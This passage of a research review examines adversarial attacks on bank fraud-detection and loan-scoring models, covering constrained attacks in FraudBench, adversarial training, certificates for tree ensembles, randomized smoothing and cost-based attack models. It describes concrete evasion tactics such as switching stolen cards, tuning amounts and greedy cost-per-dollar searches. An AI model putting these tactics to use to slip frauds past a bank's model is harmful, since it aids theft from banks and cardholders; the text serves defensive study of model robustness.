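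The bank would have to estimate very small probabilities if it tested on a distribution wide enough to include everything an attacker might send, an approach similar to one Wu and Hilton suggest for detecting models that behave well only during testing. If there are $10^{12}$ feasible payments, all equally likely in the test, a flaw that affects one of them has a probability of $10^{-12}$, a thousand times smaller than that of the rarest output in their experiments. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every input in its stated set, however unlikely.

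Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts assume the same distribution in testing and deployment, and that real adversaries may adapt.

### Alerts and reserves

A forecast of ordinary failures is still useful for detecting an unusual rise in failures. Suppose the payment service expects 30 failures a day, the upper bound from its million clean tests. If failures occur independently, 50 or more should occur in a day about once every five years, so 50 is a reasonable alert threshold. The attack in the earlier example would cross it on the first day.

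This works only if the bank learns of failures quickly. Near misses are available sooner, and Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use. A payment service could count the payments its model narrowly approves. Amazon's fraud team found that fraudsters' orders tend to cluster just below the decision threshold, so an unexpected surplus there may reveal an attacker before any customer complains.

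A patient thief could still stay below the alert's threshold. Five extra frauds a day, on top of 30 ordinary ones, would trigger the alert only about once in 100 days. If each fraud took $500, the thief would have stolen about $250,000 by then.

The bank can also use this forecast to decide how much to reserve for accidental failures. At 30 failures a day and $500 each, it would set aside about $5.5 million a year. At the model's true rate of ten a day, failures would cost only about $1.8 million, but the bank has to reserve the larger amount because it doesn't know the true rate.

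An overestimate only makes the reserve larger than necessary, but it makes the alert too slow. Parulekar and Liu found that the best estimation method depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. Wu and Hilton's recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, which helps when underestimates are much worse. Parulekar and Liu's own method generally did better when the two errors were about equally bad. A bank might reasonably use the first method for its reserve and the second for its alerts. Neither method estimates how much to set aside for an attack, which depends on how much money can leave before someone stops the attack.

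## Fraud and loan models tested with FraudBench

A bank can test its own model by attacking it and counting how many altered records get through. The count is informative only if the records are feasible, meaning that a real attacker could submit them. Researchers developed most of the standard attacks for image recognition, where feasibility is rarely a problem because almost any slightly altered photograph is still possible, whereas a slightly altered loan application may describe a loan that cannot exist.

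In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a loan model and then discarded the impossible records, which left about four successes. When they instead built the rules that records must follow into the attack, it succeeded more than 2,800 times.

### Which altered records could exist

An attack on an image classifier typically starts from a photograph $x$ and searches for an altered version $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong, subject to

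$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and explains why limits on the size of a change work less well for tables. Changing one field from "employed" to "unemployed" is a tiny edit, but the record then describes a different applicant, whom the lender may be right to reject. An altered record must also leave some fields unchanged, such as date of birth. Each field has a type and a range, so an age must be a whole number and a card brand must come from a fixed list. Related fields must also agree, so total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

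Loans have a rule of this last kind. If someone borrows an amount $L$ at a monthly interest rate $r$ for $t$ months, the monthly instalment must be

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}.$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. An attack that changes each field independently might find that the model approves the application if only the instalment drops, to $325. But a loan with those terms can't have that instalment, and a simple check would reject the application before it reached the model. To get an instalment of $325, the applicant would have to borrow about $9,785 instead, or change the rate or the term, and any of these changes may also affect the model's decision.

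An attack's success can also depend on which fields the attacker controls. A borrower can choose the loan amount and misstate an income but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. In the card-fraud experiment described earlier, which used synthetic data, Lunghi and colleagues found that a random forest missed 75% of the first 4,000 chosen frauds when the attacker controlled every field, including the card's history. It missed 28% when the attacker controlled only the payment's own details, compared with about 18% of ordinary frauds. Limiting the attacker's control didn't protect the neural network, which missed at least 89% either way.

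### Scoring a model when fraud is rare

An attack on a fraud model can succeed without a visible drop in accuracy. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression model on the European card data. This type of model turns a weighted sum of the fields into a probability. The attack cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 92% to 56%, while its accuracy stayed at 99%.

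FraudBench therefore uses the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. It combines recall, the share of frauds caught, with precision, the share of flagged records that really are frauds. To calculate the area, one sorts the test records from most to least suspicious and goes down the list. Each time a fraud appears, one notes the precision so far. With $m$ frauds and a precision of $P_i$ at the $i$-th one,

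$$\text{PR-AUC} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P_i.$$

If a list of ten payments has frauds in first and fourth place, the precision is 1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, so the score is their average, 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.0017 for the European card payments and 0.20 for the loans below. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

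### One attack under four protocols

Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Frauds or defaults | Main rules for an altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cards | Card payments with anonymised fields | 284,807 | 0.17% | None that can be stated, because the fields are anonymous |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
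| Lending Club | Loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, no more open accounts than total accounts, valid loan term |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, plausible ranges |

They trained three kinds of model on each: a small neural network, XGBoost (a widely used program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the earlier trees' errors), and an ensemble that averages the predictions of the network, XGBoost and logistic regression.

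The main attack, CAPGD, has full access to the neural network. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a small change in each field, and nudges the fields in the direction that increases the error. It does this ten times and never moves a field more than 0.1 from its original value. Zeng and colleagues rescaled the numerical fields so that 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. They then ran the attack under four protocols:

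1. Unconstrained: the attack may produce any record within the budget.
2. Filtered: the attack runs as before, and the researchers then discard the records that break a rule.
3. Constrained: software repairs the record after every step, so the attack continues from a record that obeys the repaired rule.
4. Constrained and limited: the attack may also change only the fields that a real attacker could influence.

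One step of the last protocol looks like this:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(\text{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(t)} + m \odot \Delta^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Delta^{(t)}$ is the proposed change, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that cancels changes to fields outside the attacker's control. $\text{Proj}_\varepsilon$ keeps the record within the budget, and $\Pi$ repairs it. For loans, $\Pi$ overwrites the instalment with the value the formula gives. For categories, it sets the largest share to 1 and the rest to 0, which removes impossible mixtures such as a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard.

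### Loans and online payments give opposite results

These results are for the neural network, averaged over three runs. A feasible success is a record that obeys all the stated rules and changes the model's decision.

| Protocol | Lending Club: feasible successes | Lending Club: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: feasible successes | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
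| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Filtered | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Constrained | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Constrained and limited | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

The unconstrained attack changed each field separately, so the instalment almost never matched the formula and few of the resulting loans were possible. Once the repair step corrected the instalment, most of the successful attacks were feasible. A lender that only filtered out the impossible loans from the unconstrained attack would see the score move from 0.308 to 0.306 and wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

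The attack changed 2,832 decisions, which is a lot for a test set of about 26,800 loans, of which about 5,400 had gone bad. When a fifth of the loans are bad, a model that ranks them exactly backwards scores about 0.11, so the attacked model's score of 0.105 means it treated nearly every bad loan as safer than nearly every good one. The model wasn't strong before the attack either, since its score of 0.308 was not far above the 0.20 of a random ranking.

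Limiting the attacker to certain fields increased the feasible successes on Lending Club and almost eliminated them on IEEE-CIS. FraudBench also reports the feasible share of all successes, from which the totals can be calculated. On Lending Club, the attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the limit. The limit only stopped it from altering fields in ways that broke other rules, so the feasible share rose from 73% to 100%. On IEEE-CIS, total successes fell from about 198 to about 4.

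Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the fields each model relies on. A borrower supplies or influences much of what the loan model uses, including the loan's amount and purpose and the borrower's income. The payment model relies mostly on fields that the payment platform computes and that a fraudster cannot set directly. A lender could therefore verify the self-reported fields that affect its model most.

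The IEEE-CIS result probably makes the payment model look safer than it is, because fraudsters can change some computed fields indirectly. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, 2023) shows how changing a payment also changes the fields that summarise payment history. If a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 lowers the hourly total to $1,150. Switching to another stolen card resets the count of recent payments to one. Card switches were among the most effective moves in the paper's experiments, but an attack that freezes all the history fields excludes them.

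FraudBench's repair of categories has a similar effect. The attack can change each category column by only 0.1, so it can make a Visa card at most 10% another brand, and the repair then restores it to Visa. By these formulas, the constrained attack can never switch card brands, though a thief with stolen cards of two brands easily could.

In another respect, the attacker in FraudBench is unrealistically strong, because borrowers and card thieves do not normally have access to the bank's model and its gradients.

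### Retraining on attacked records

Adversarial training worked best of the defences Zeng and colleagues tried on the neural network. They added attacked records to the training data, then attacked the new model under the constrained and limited protocol.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Adversarially trained, attacked | Extreme values clipped, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
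| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping limits values to within three standard deviations of the average. It was unlikely to work here, because the attack moves values by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and rarely pushes them past that limit. Clipping also alters genuine extreme values, which may be why it made the model worse on both payment datasets. Ensembling was inconsistent, with the best score under attack on the European cards (0.794) but only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS.

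The score of 0.316 on Lending Club is suspiciously high, because it exceeds the undefended model's score without an attack. Zeng and colleagues used CAPGD both to train the model and to test it, so training may have fitted the model to that particular attack.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of this effect on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They trained each model on ordinary data, on data that included one kind of attack, or on a mixture, then tested it against every kind. The attacks could change only fields an applicant might plausibly manipulate, such as income, debt ratio, card balances and the purpose of the loan. One attack, FGSM, takes a single step of fixed size along the gradient, and PGD takes many smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper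 noise sets random fields to their minimum or maximum without using gradients.

The table gives the results for a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The measure is ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
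| Ordinary only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The model trained on FGSM was better at spotting bad loans when FGSM had altered the applications (0.980) than when nothing had been altered (0.901). Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM moves the altered fields by a fixed amount, and that the model learns to recognise the shift. The attack appears to have altered only bad loans, because the ordinary model classified exactly the same share of good loans correctly with and without FGSM. Any sign of tampering would therefore have identified a future default. A lender couldn't rely on this, because real borrowers who repay their loans also exaggerate their incomes.

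The gains largely disappeared when the model faced a different kind of attack. FGSM training carried over almost perfectly to PGD, which uses the same gradients, but gave no protection against salt-and-pepper noise. After training on the noise, the transformer caught 47% of bad loans under DeepFool, slightly fewer than the 51% caught by the undefended model. Mixed training gave the most even protection, but it only covers attacks the lender thought to include, and the KataGo experiments showed how quickly a new attack can get around training on old ones.

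The overall scores support Niewzwaag and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training did little harm to the neural network's and the transformer's performance on ordinary data. However, the FGSM-trained transformer caught only 68% of ordinary bad loans, down from 76%. Its accuracy still rose from 82% to 85% because it approved more of the good loans, which are far more numerous. A lender usually loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so it would need to readjust the approval threshold before using this model.

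Melo and colleagues tested adversarial training on a tree model, using about 34 million online card payments from a payment network. Their attack tries different amounts, times, cards and locations and keeps the changes that lower the fraud score, so it needs the scores but no gradients. Adversarial training avoided a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks and a near-total failure under very aggressive ones. On ordinary payments, the retrained models were 4–7% worse than the original at catching fraud while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of legitimate payments. These results are closer to a bank's situation than the others, although the test attacks came from the same kind of search as the training attacks.

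### Tree models and transferred attacks

Gradient attacks don't work directly on decision trees. A tree's output changes in steps, such as when a payment crosses $200, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FraudBench therefore attacks XGBoost with Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help the attack. On Lending Club, Square Attack succeeded about 290 times against XGBoost and about 2,800 times against the neural network. This fits the earlier finding that random forests resist chosen frauds better than neural networks do.

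The ranking of models depends on how one scores the attack. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network was the most robust of the three models under the unconstrained protocol and XGBoost the least, but the order reversed after filtering. These results don't show which model a bank should choose, because Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only under those two protocols. They did not test XGBoost against an attack with the rules built in, although tree models are the main type at the European banks that Singh and colleagues surveyed.

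The tree models also did much worse under HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's final decisions, as a fraudster would. On the European card data, it cut XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.002, while Square Attack left it at 0.774. HopSkipJump normally searches for the smallest change that succeeds instead of keeping within a fixed limit, so its changes may have been larger. Zeng and colleagues treat it as a partial cross-check because running it everywhere was impractical.

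An attacker can also avoid needing the real model's gradients by attacking a different model and submitting the results to the real one. Fok and colleagues took 36 altered frauds that had fooled their logistic regression model and gave them to a random forest trained on the same dataset. The forest missed 34 of them (94%), although before the attack it had caught 95% of the frauds in its test set.

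This is weak evidence that card fraudsters could do the same. The attack moved each of the 28 anonymised fields up or down by 2.2, and nobody making a payment sets those fields directly. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, it also lowered the purchase amount from 19.73 to 17.53, and the same shift would make the price of a one-euro purchase negative. The two models learned from the same data, which an outsider would not have, and the Go adversaries did much worse against unfamiliar programs. Without a comparison with random shifts of the same size, it's also hard to tell how much of the effect came from the attack's choice of directions and how much from the size of the shifts.

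A fraudster needs labelled past payments to build a substitute model, and these are difficult to get. Genuine payments are easier to obtain, and copying them can work quite well. Lunghi and colleagues had an attacker imitate the patterns in 1,000 genuine payments from their synthetic data. The random forest let through up to 85% of the imitations when the attacker controlled every field, but only about a quarter when the attacker controlled just the payment's own details.

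### Few frauds, no prices and a changing economy

Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment three times, which is few for such rare events. They used a tenth of each dataset and a fifth of that for testing, so the European card test set contained only about ten frauds. The undefended network scored 0.683 ± 0.189 on that set without an attack, so the results there are weak evidence about which defence is better.

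The attack budget also isn't tied to money. Borrowers' incomes in the data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used have a standard deviation of about $62,000. In data with a similar spread, a change of 0.1 on FraudBench's scale would let a borrower misstate their income by about $6,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues also set the budget at 0.1, but they scaled each field from its minimum to its maximum. The highest income in their data was $8.7 million, so unless they removed the largest incomes as outliers, a borrower could add $870,000. Neither amount reflects the effort or risk of making the false claim. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no feasible change would work; that would require a certificate.

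Models might also be easier to attack in bad economic times. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) trained one loan model on months when the stock market was calm and another on volatile months. The same attack lowered the ROC AUC by 0.045 in the calm period and by 0.088 in the volatile one, a ratio of 1.97.

Several problems make this result doubtful. Both models had a perfect ROC AUC of 1.0 before the attack, while Niewzwaag and colleagues got about 0.90 on loans from the same lender. A perfect score on loan defaults usually means that some field reveals the outcome, such as payments recorded after the loan was made. Baviskar also estimated the gradients of a tree model by changing each field by 0.0001, which would seldom cross one of the tree's split points. The attack also raised the expected loss per loan by slightly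 less in the volatile period ($320) than in the calm one ($334). The idea is worth retesting on data without these problems.

### What is known about real fraudsters

There is little direct evidence of how criminals probe deployed models, apart from the orders that cluster just below Amazon's threshold. Melo and colleagues interviewed experts on card fraud to decide what their simulated attacker should do. The common tactics were changing the amount, waiting, switching to another stolen card and faking a location, none of which requires any knowledge of machine learning.

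*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), which has a co-author at the payment company Worldline, describes how a determined group might attack a fraud-detection model. The group would get a batch of stolen cards and use test payments to work out what the model considers genuine. Besides paying for the cards, it would have to get around automatic checks that limit how often it can use each one. The feedback is also unreliable, because an investigator may block a card some time after the model has approved a payment. With enough cards, the group could use each one only once, which would avoid most of these difficulties. Lunghi and colleagues don't say how many cards that would take.

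Most fraudsters seem to know less than this. In a doctoral thesis that models fraudsters' behaviour from industrial data, Lunghi concludes that they have limited knowledge of the cards they steal. Earlier research on first frauds with newly stolen cards suggests that most thieves ignore how the owner spent. But fraudsters do learn over time. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) list among the main difficulties of real fraud detection that fraudsters change their strategies and that investigators can check only a small set of payments promptly. The limit on checking also makes it harder for a bank to notice that someone is probing its model. Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) tried to use the changes in strategy by modelling fraud as a process that unfolds over time and generating extra training examples from the model.

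If real attackers work by trial and error, the standard attacks may be the wrong ones to test. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) found that under card-fraud conditions, a naive random-sampling attack outperformed every established method they tried. In the Feedzai experiments, random search succeeded against 20–80% of frauds, depending on how large a change it could make, and only one of the more sophisticated searches consistently beat it.

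This uncertainty makes it hard for a bank to decide how much to prioritise robustness. Overestimating attackers leads to more false alarms and missed ordinary frauds every day, while underestimating them may leave the bank with no defence when a good attack arrives. Whether Feedzai's 4–7% loss on ordinary payments is worthwhile depends on how often such attacks happen, and banks have no good estimate of that.

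## Proofs and cost limits for fraud and credit models

If a bank has attacked its own model without success, it can look for a certificate, which is a proof that no input change within a stated set will fool the model, including changes its testers didn't try. Alternatively, the bank can accept that some changes will fool the model and make them cost the attacker more than they bring in.

For a record $x$ and a set $A(x)$ of permitted changes, a certificate establishes that

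$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

Attacks can greatly overestimate how much a record must change before the decision flips. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared an established attack with an exact search on a tree model that detects web spam. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack moved the fields by 0.027 on average to change the decision, about 35 times the 0.00076 that the exact search needed.

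A certificate proves that a model's decision would stay the same under the input changes it covers, not that the decision is right. A model that wrongly approves a fraud can therefore be certified to keep approving that fraud.

### Two trees and one applicant

Suppose a lender's model consists of two decision trees. Each tree gives the applicant a score, and the model approves the loan if the scores add up to more than zero.

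- Tree 1 gives −3 if income is at most $52,000 and +1 if it is higher.
- Tree 2 gives +2 to anyone who has held the same job for at least two years. It gives everyone else +1 if their income is at most $50,000 and −2 if it is higher.

Tree 2 treats income oddly, but trees fitted to noisy data can contain quirks like this.

An applicant earns $48,000 and started a new job a year ago. The total is −3 + 1 = −2, so the model rejects the application. Could the applicant get the loan by overstating their income by up to $6,000? There are far too many possible incomes to try one by one, but the model's output depends only on which leaf, or end point, the applicant reaches in each tree. With the length of employment fixed, each tree has two reachable leaves, which makes four pairs:

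| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Incomes that reach both leaves | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +1 | $48,000 to $50,000 | −2 | Reject |
| −3 | −2 | Above $50,000, up to $52,000 | −5 | Reject |
| +1 | −2 | Above $52,000, up to $54,000 | −1 | Reject |
| +1 | +1 | None | +2 | Would approve |

The only pair that leads to an approval requires an income both above $52,000 and at most $50,000, which is impossible, so the check certifies the rejection. Neither tree has a split above $52,000, so the proof covers overstatements of any size.

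The proof does not cover a lie about length of employment. If the applicant claims two years of employment, Tree 2's score becomes +2. That lie alone also fails, because the total is −1. But if the applicant also claims an income of $53,000, the total is +3 and the model approves the loan. Separate proofs for income and length of employment would both be correct, but the applicant could still cheat by changing both inputs.

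### Checking hundreds of trees

A model with 100 trees of 16 leaves each has about $10^{120}$ combinations of leaves, so a lender can't list them all. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, expressed the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1:

$$\min\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{l} v_l z_l > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{l \in T} z_l = 1 \;\text{ for each tree } T$$

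Here $d$ is the size of the change, $v_l$ is the score at leaf $l$, and $z_l$ is 1 if the altered record reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Further constraints keep the splits consistent. For example, an income of at most $50,000 must also be at most $52,000, which rules out the impossible pair in the table. The decision is certified if the smallest change that flips it is larger than any the attacker can make.

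The program can include other rules of the data, such as that a card has exactly one brand. The formula for loan instalments is harder to include because it isn't linear. A certificate is still valid if a rule is left out, because the solver checks all the possible loans along with some impossible ones, but the lender will fail to certify some applicants who couldn't really cheat. Leaving out a field that the attacker can change is much worse, because the certificate then doesn't cover real attacks that use that field.

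Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Each tree can encode one condition of a logic puzzle, so finding an input with a positive score can be as hard as solving the puzzle. They saw this difficulty in practice with a 1,000-tree model that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. After they trained the model on attacked images, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer. The training made the model harder to fool by changing a few pixels but easier to fool by other kinds of change.

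Chen and colleagues' faster method may fail to certify a safe decision but never certifies an unsafe one. The simplest version adds up each tree's highest reachable score without checking that one record could reach all those leaves. For the loan applicant, this gives 1 + 1 = 2, so it can't certify the rejection. A better version puts the trees into small groups, lists the combinations of leaves that one record could reach within each group, and adds up the groups' highest scores. Grouping the two trees in the example gives the exact answer.

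On one large dataset, the exact search took 68 minutes per record and the faster method took 1.3 seconds. The faster method could guarantee a distance that was 79% of the true one. It also lets a lender set a separate range for each field, so date of birth can stay fixed while income may rise but not fall.

Large models are still hard to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. Random forests were also much harder to verify than boosted trees. This is unfortunate because random forests did well against adversarially chosen frauds in the earlier experiments.

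### Models that are easy to verify

A bank can also choose a model designed to be easy to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) changes how a popular program builds trees. If an attacker can move a field by at most $k$, different trees must split that field at values more than $2k$ apart. A change to one field can then affect at most one tree. If each field has its own limit of $k$, adding up the trees' worst scores gives the model's exact worst score, because a single input can produce all of them at once. The two trees in the loan example fail this test because their income splits are only $2,000 apart.

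This method verified 500 records of web-spam data in 4 seconds, while an existing tool took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced the idea for trees that vote, with a limited loss of predictive power. Boosted trees did better, losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy in Calzavara and colleagues' tests.

The new model was certifiably right on 79% of the web-spam records, even if an attacker could set any three of the 254 fields to any value. But 70% of the records belong to one class, so a model that always chose that class would be certifiably right on 70%, since no attack could change its answers. The imbalance is far greater in card fraud, so a bank should calculate the certified share for frauds alone.

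Certificates for past records also don't cover a fraudster's new payment that resembles none of them. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole input space instead. The trees' split points divide this space into regions within which the model's output is constant. Naik and colleagues' tool estimates how many of these regions contain inputs whose score would shift by more than a chosen amount if certain fields changed and the rest stayed the same. They designed it to find unfair treatment by race or gender, but a bank could select the fields that a fraudster controls. They tested it on models with 10 to 100 trees. In the tool's estimate, a region that no real payment could fall into counts as much as one that contains thousands of payments.

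Some methods called certificates don't provide this kind of proof. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) uses its certificates to score how brittle each prediction is on several credit datasets. One of its measures is "greedy flip robustness", but a greedy search that finds no change that flips a decision doesn't prove that none exists.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing uses only a model's outputs, so it can certify almost any model, including neural networks, which have no leaves to list. The bank makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common output. A small change to the record changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

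Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, state the standard guarantee. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies get a certain decision, the vote cannot change for any record within a distance

$$r = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

of the original. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\tau$ is the share of votes that the decision needs, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For a simple majority, $\tau = 1/2$ and the second term is zero.

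Suppose a lender scales each field by its standard deviation and adds noise with $\sigma = 0.25$. If the model rejects 99% of an applicant's noisy copies, then $r = 0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. Incomes in the Lending Club data have a standard deviation of about $62,000, so the vote would still reject the applicant if they overstated their income by up to about $36,000 and changed nothing else.

The lender has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Even if all 10,000 copies in the sample get the same decision, the lender can conclude from the rule of three only that $p$ is above 99.97%, which limits $r$ to about $3.4\sigma$.

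The noise in this example typically moves income by about $15,000, which can blur real differences between applicants. Because noise is added to each field independently, the fields no longer fit the instalment formula, and most of the copies the model votes on are impossible loans. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the bank has to use the vote instead of the original model's output for its real decisions. Ten million payments a day, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, would require 100 billion model runs a day.

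The formula also assumes that every field is a number that can change by small amounts, which a category such as card brand can't do. A bank can add noise to categories by replacing some of them at random, but a change of category then alters the probabilities in jumps, so the simple distance formula no longer works. Certifying the numbers and categories separately isn't enough either, as the applicant with two lies shows.

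Delattre and colleagues derive a joint certificate for numerical and categorical fields. They tested it on census data, using a simple model that predicts whether a person has a high income. When no categories could change and the numerical fields could move by a total distance of 1.9 standard deviations, the model's predictions were both correct and certified for just over 30% of people. When two categories could change, no predictions were certified beyond a distance of 0.75. They describe this experiment as a sanity check, and their main tests use images and text.

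The guarantee also covers small changes to fields the fraudster can't alter, but not a large change to the one field the fraudster fully controls.

### Models that move only one way

Some attacks become impossible if a model's score can move in only one direction when a field changes. Suppose a fraud model uses the number of payments attempted with a card in the past hour. A fraudster can raise this number by making extra small payments, but can't erase earlier attempts. If the designers ensure that the risk score $s$ never falls when the number rises, then

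$$x'_j \ge x_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(x') \ge s(x),$$

where $j$ is the field in question and the other fields stay the same. If the model already blocks a payment, making extra attempts cannot get it through. This holds for every payment, including ones unlike any in the test data, and the bank doesn't have to check them individually.

Designers can build this property into a tree model. Wherever a tree splits on the field, every leaf on the higher side must have a risk score at least as high as every leaf on the lower side. If every tree satisfies this rule, their sum has the property too. Tree 2 in the loan example breaks the corresponding rule for approvals, because its score falls from +1 to −2 as income rises.

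An attacker can still exploit a one-directional model by moving a field in the direction that helps them. If higher incomes always improve an applicant's chances, for example, the applicant can overstate income. But the lender can easily check how much this helps, because the worst case is always the highest permitted income. If several such fields can each vary independently within their ranges, the lender sets them all to the permitted values most favourable to the applicant and runs the model once, however many trees it has.

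The assumption that a fraudster can only raise the number of recent attempts can also fail, because waiting an hour or switching cards resets the count. The restriction makes the model less accurate where the true relationship changes direction, for instance if both tiny test payments and very large payments are suspicious.

The most extreme option is to remove every field the attacker can change. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) uses this as a baseline for other defences. Changes to the removed fields can't affect the model's decisions, so any correct decision is certified to stay correct under those changes. The table compares the results with those of Calzavara and colleagues' trees.

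| Defence | Data | What the attacker can change | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with separated splits | Web spam | Any one field | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| Trees with separated splits | Web spam | Any three fields | 99% | 96% | 79% |
| Trees with separated splits | Handwritten digits | Any three pixels | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Fields removed | Twitter bots | The removed fields | 77.5% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
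| Fields removed | IEEE-CIS payments | Three named fields | 75.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Fields removed | Home Credit loans | 28 named fields | 68.0% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Removing the fields barely reduced performance at detecting Twitter bots, but it made the home-loan model nearly useless, with a score close to the 50% or so expected from random guessing. Any more complicated defence should at least perform better than removing the fields.

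### What an attack costs and earns

Kireev and colleagues' main proposal replaces distance with money. Each change to a field has a price, and the cost of an attack is the sum:

$$c(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i)$$

The gain $g$ is what the attacker receives if the altered record gets through. A single attack pays when $g > c$. An attacker may also have a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, so that $c \le \varepsilon$, or may insist on a minimum profit $\tau$, so that $g - c \ge \tau$. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the one in the smoothing formula.)

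For payments, Kireev and colleagues assumed that a thief could change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. They based the card figure on prices in illegal online markets. The thief's gain was the full amount of the payment. For home loans, the assumed costs ranged from $0.10 for applying on a different weekday to $1,000 for a fake degree, and claiming an extra dollar of income cost a dollar. Applicants could also pay someone with good credit to share an account, with each $10,000 assumed to halve the distance to a perfect credit score.

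The attack uses the model's score but not its internal workings. It tries every permitted change to a single field, makes the one that improves the score most per dollar, and repeats this until the decision flips or the budget runs out. Its cost was usually close to the minimum possible, and the median cost equaled the minimum, though a few attacks cost more than 100 times as much as necessary.

For example, a model blocks a stolen-card payment of $150 because its fraud score, 0.80, is above 0.50. These scores are invented, but the prices come from Kireev and colleagues.

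| Change | Price | Reduction in score | Reduction per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Card type | $20.00 | 0.35 | 0.0175 |

The search changes the email domain first and the device second, which lowers the score to 0.52. It then has to change the card too, so the attack costs $20.30 and nets $129.70. Changing only the card would have lowered the score to 0.45 for $20.00, so the search wasted 30 cents. The same attack on a $15 payment would lose money, and a thief who wanted at least $50 profit would use it only for payments of at least $70.30.

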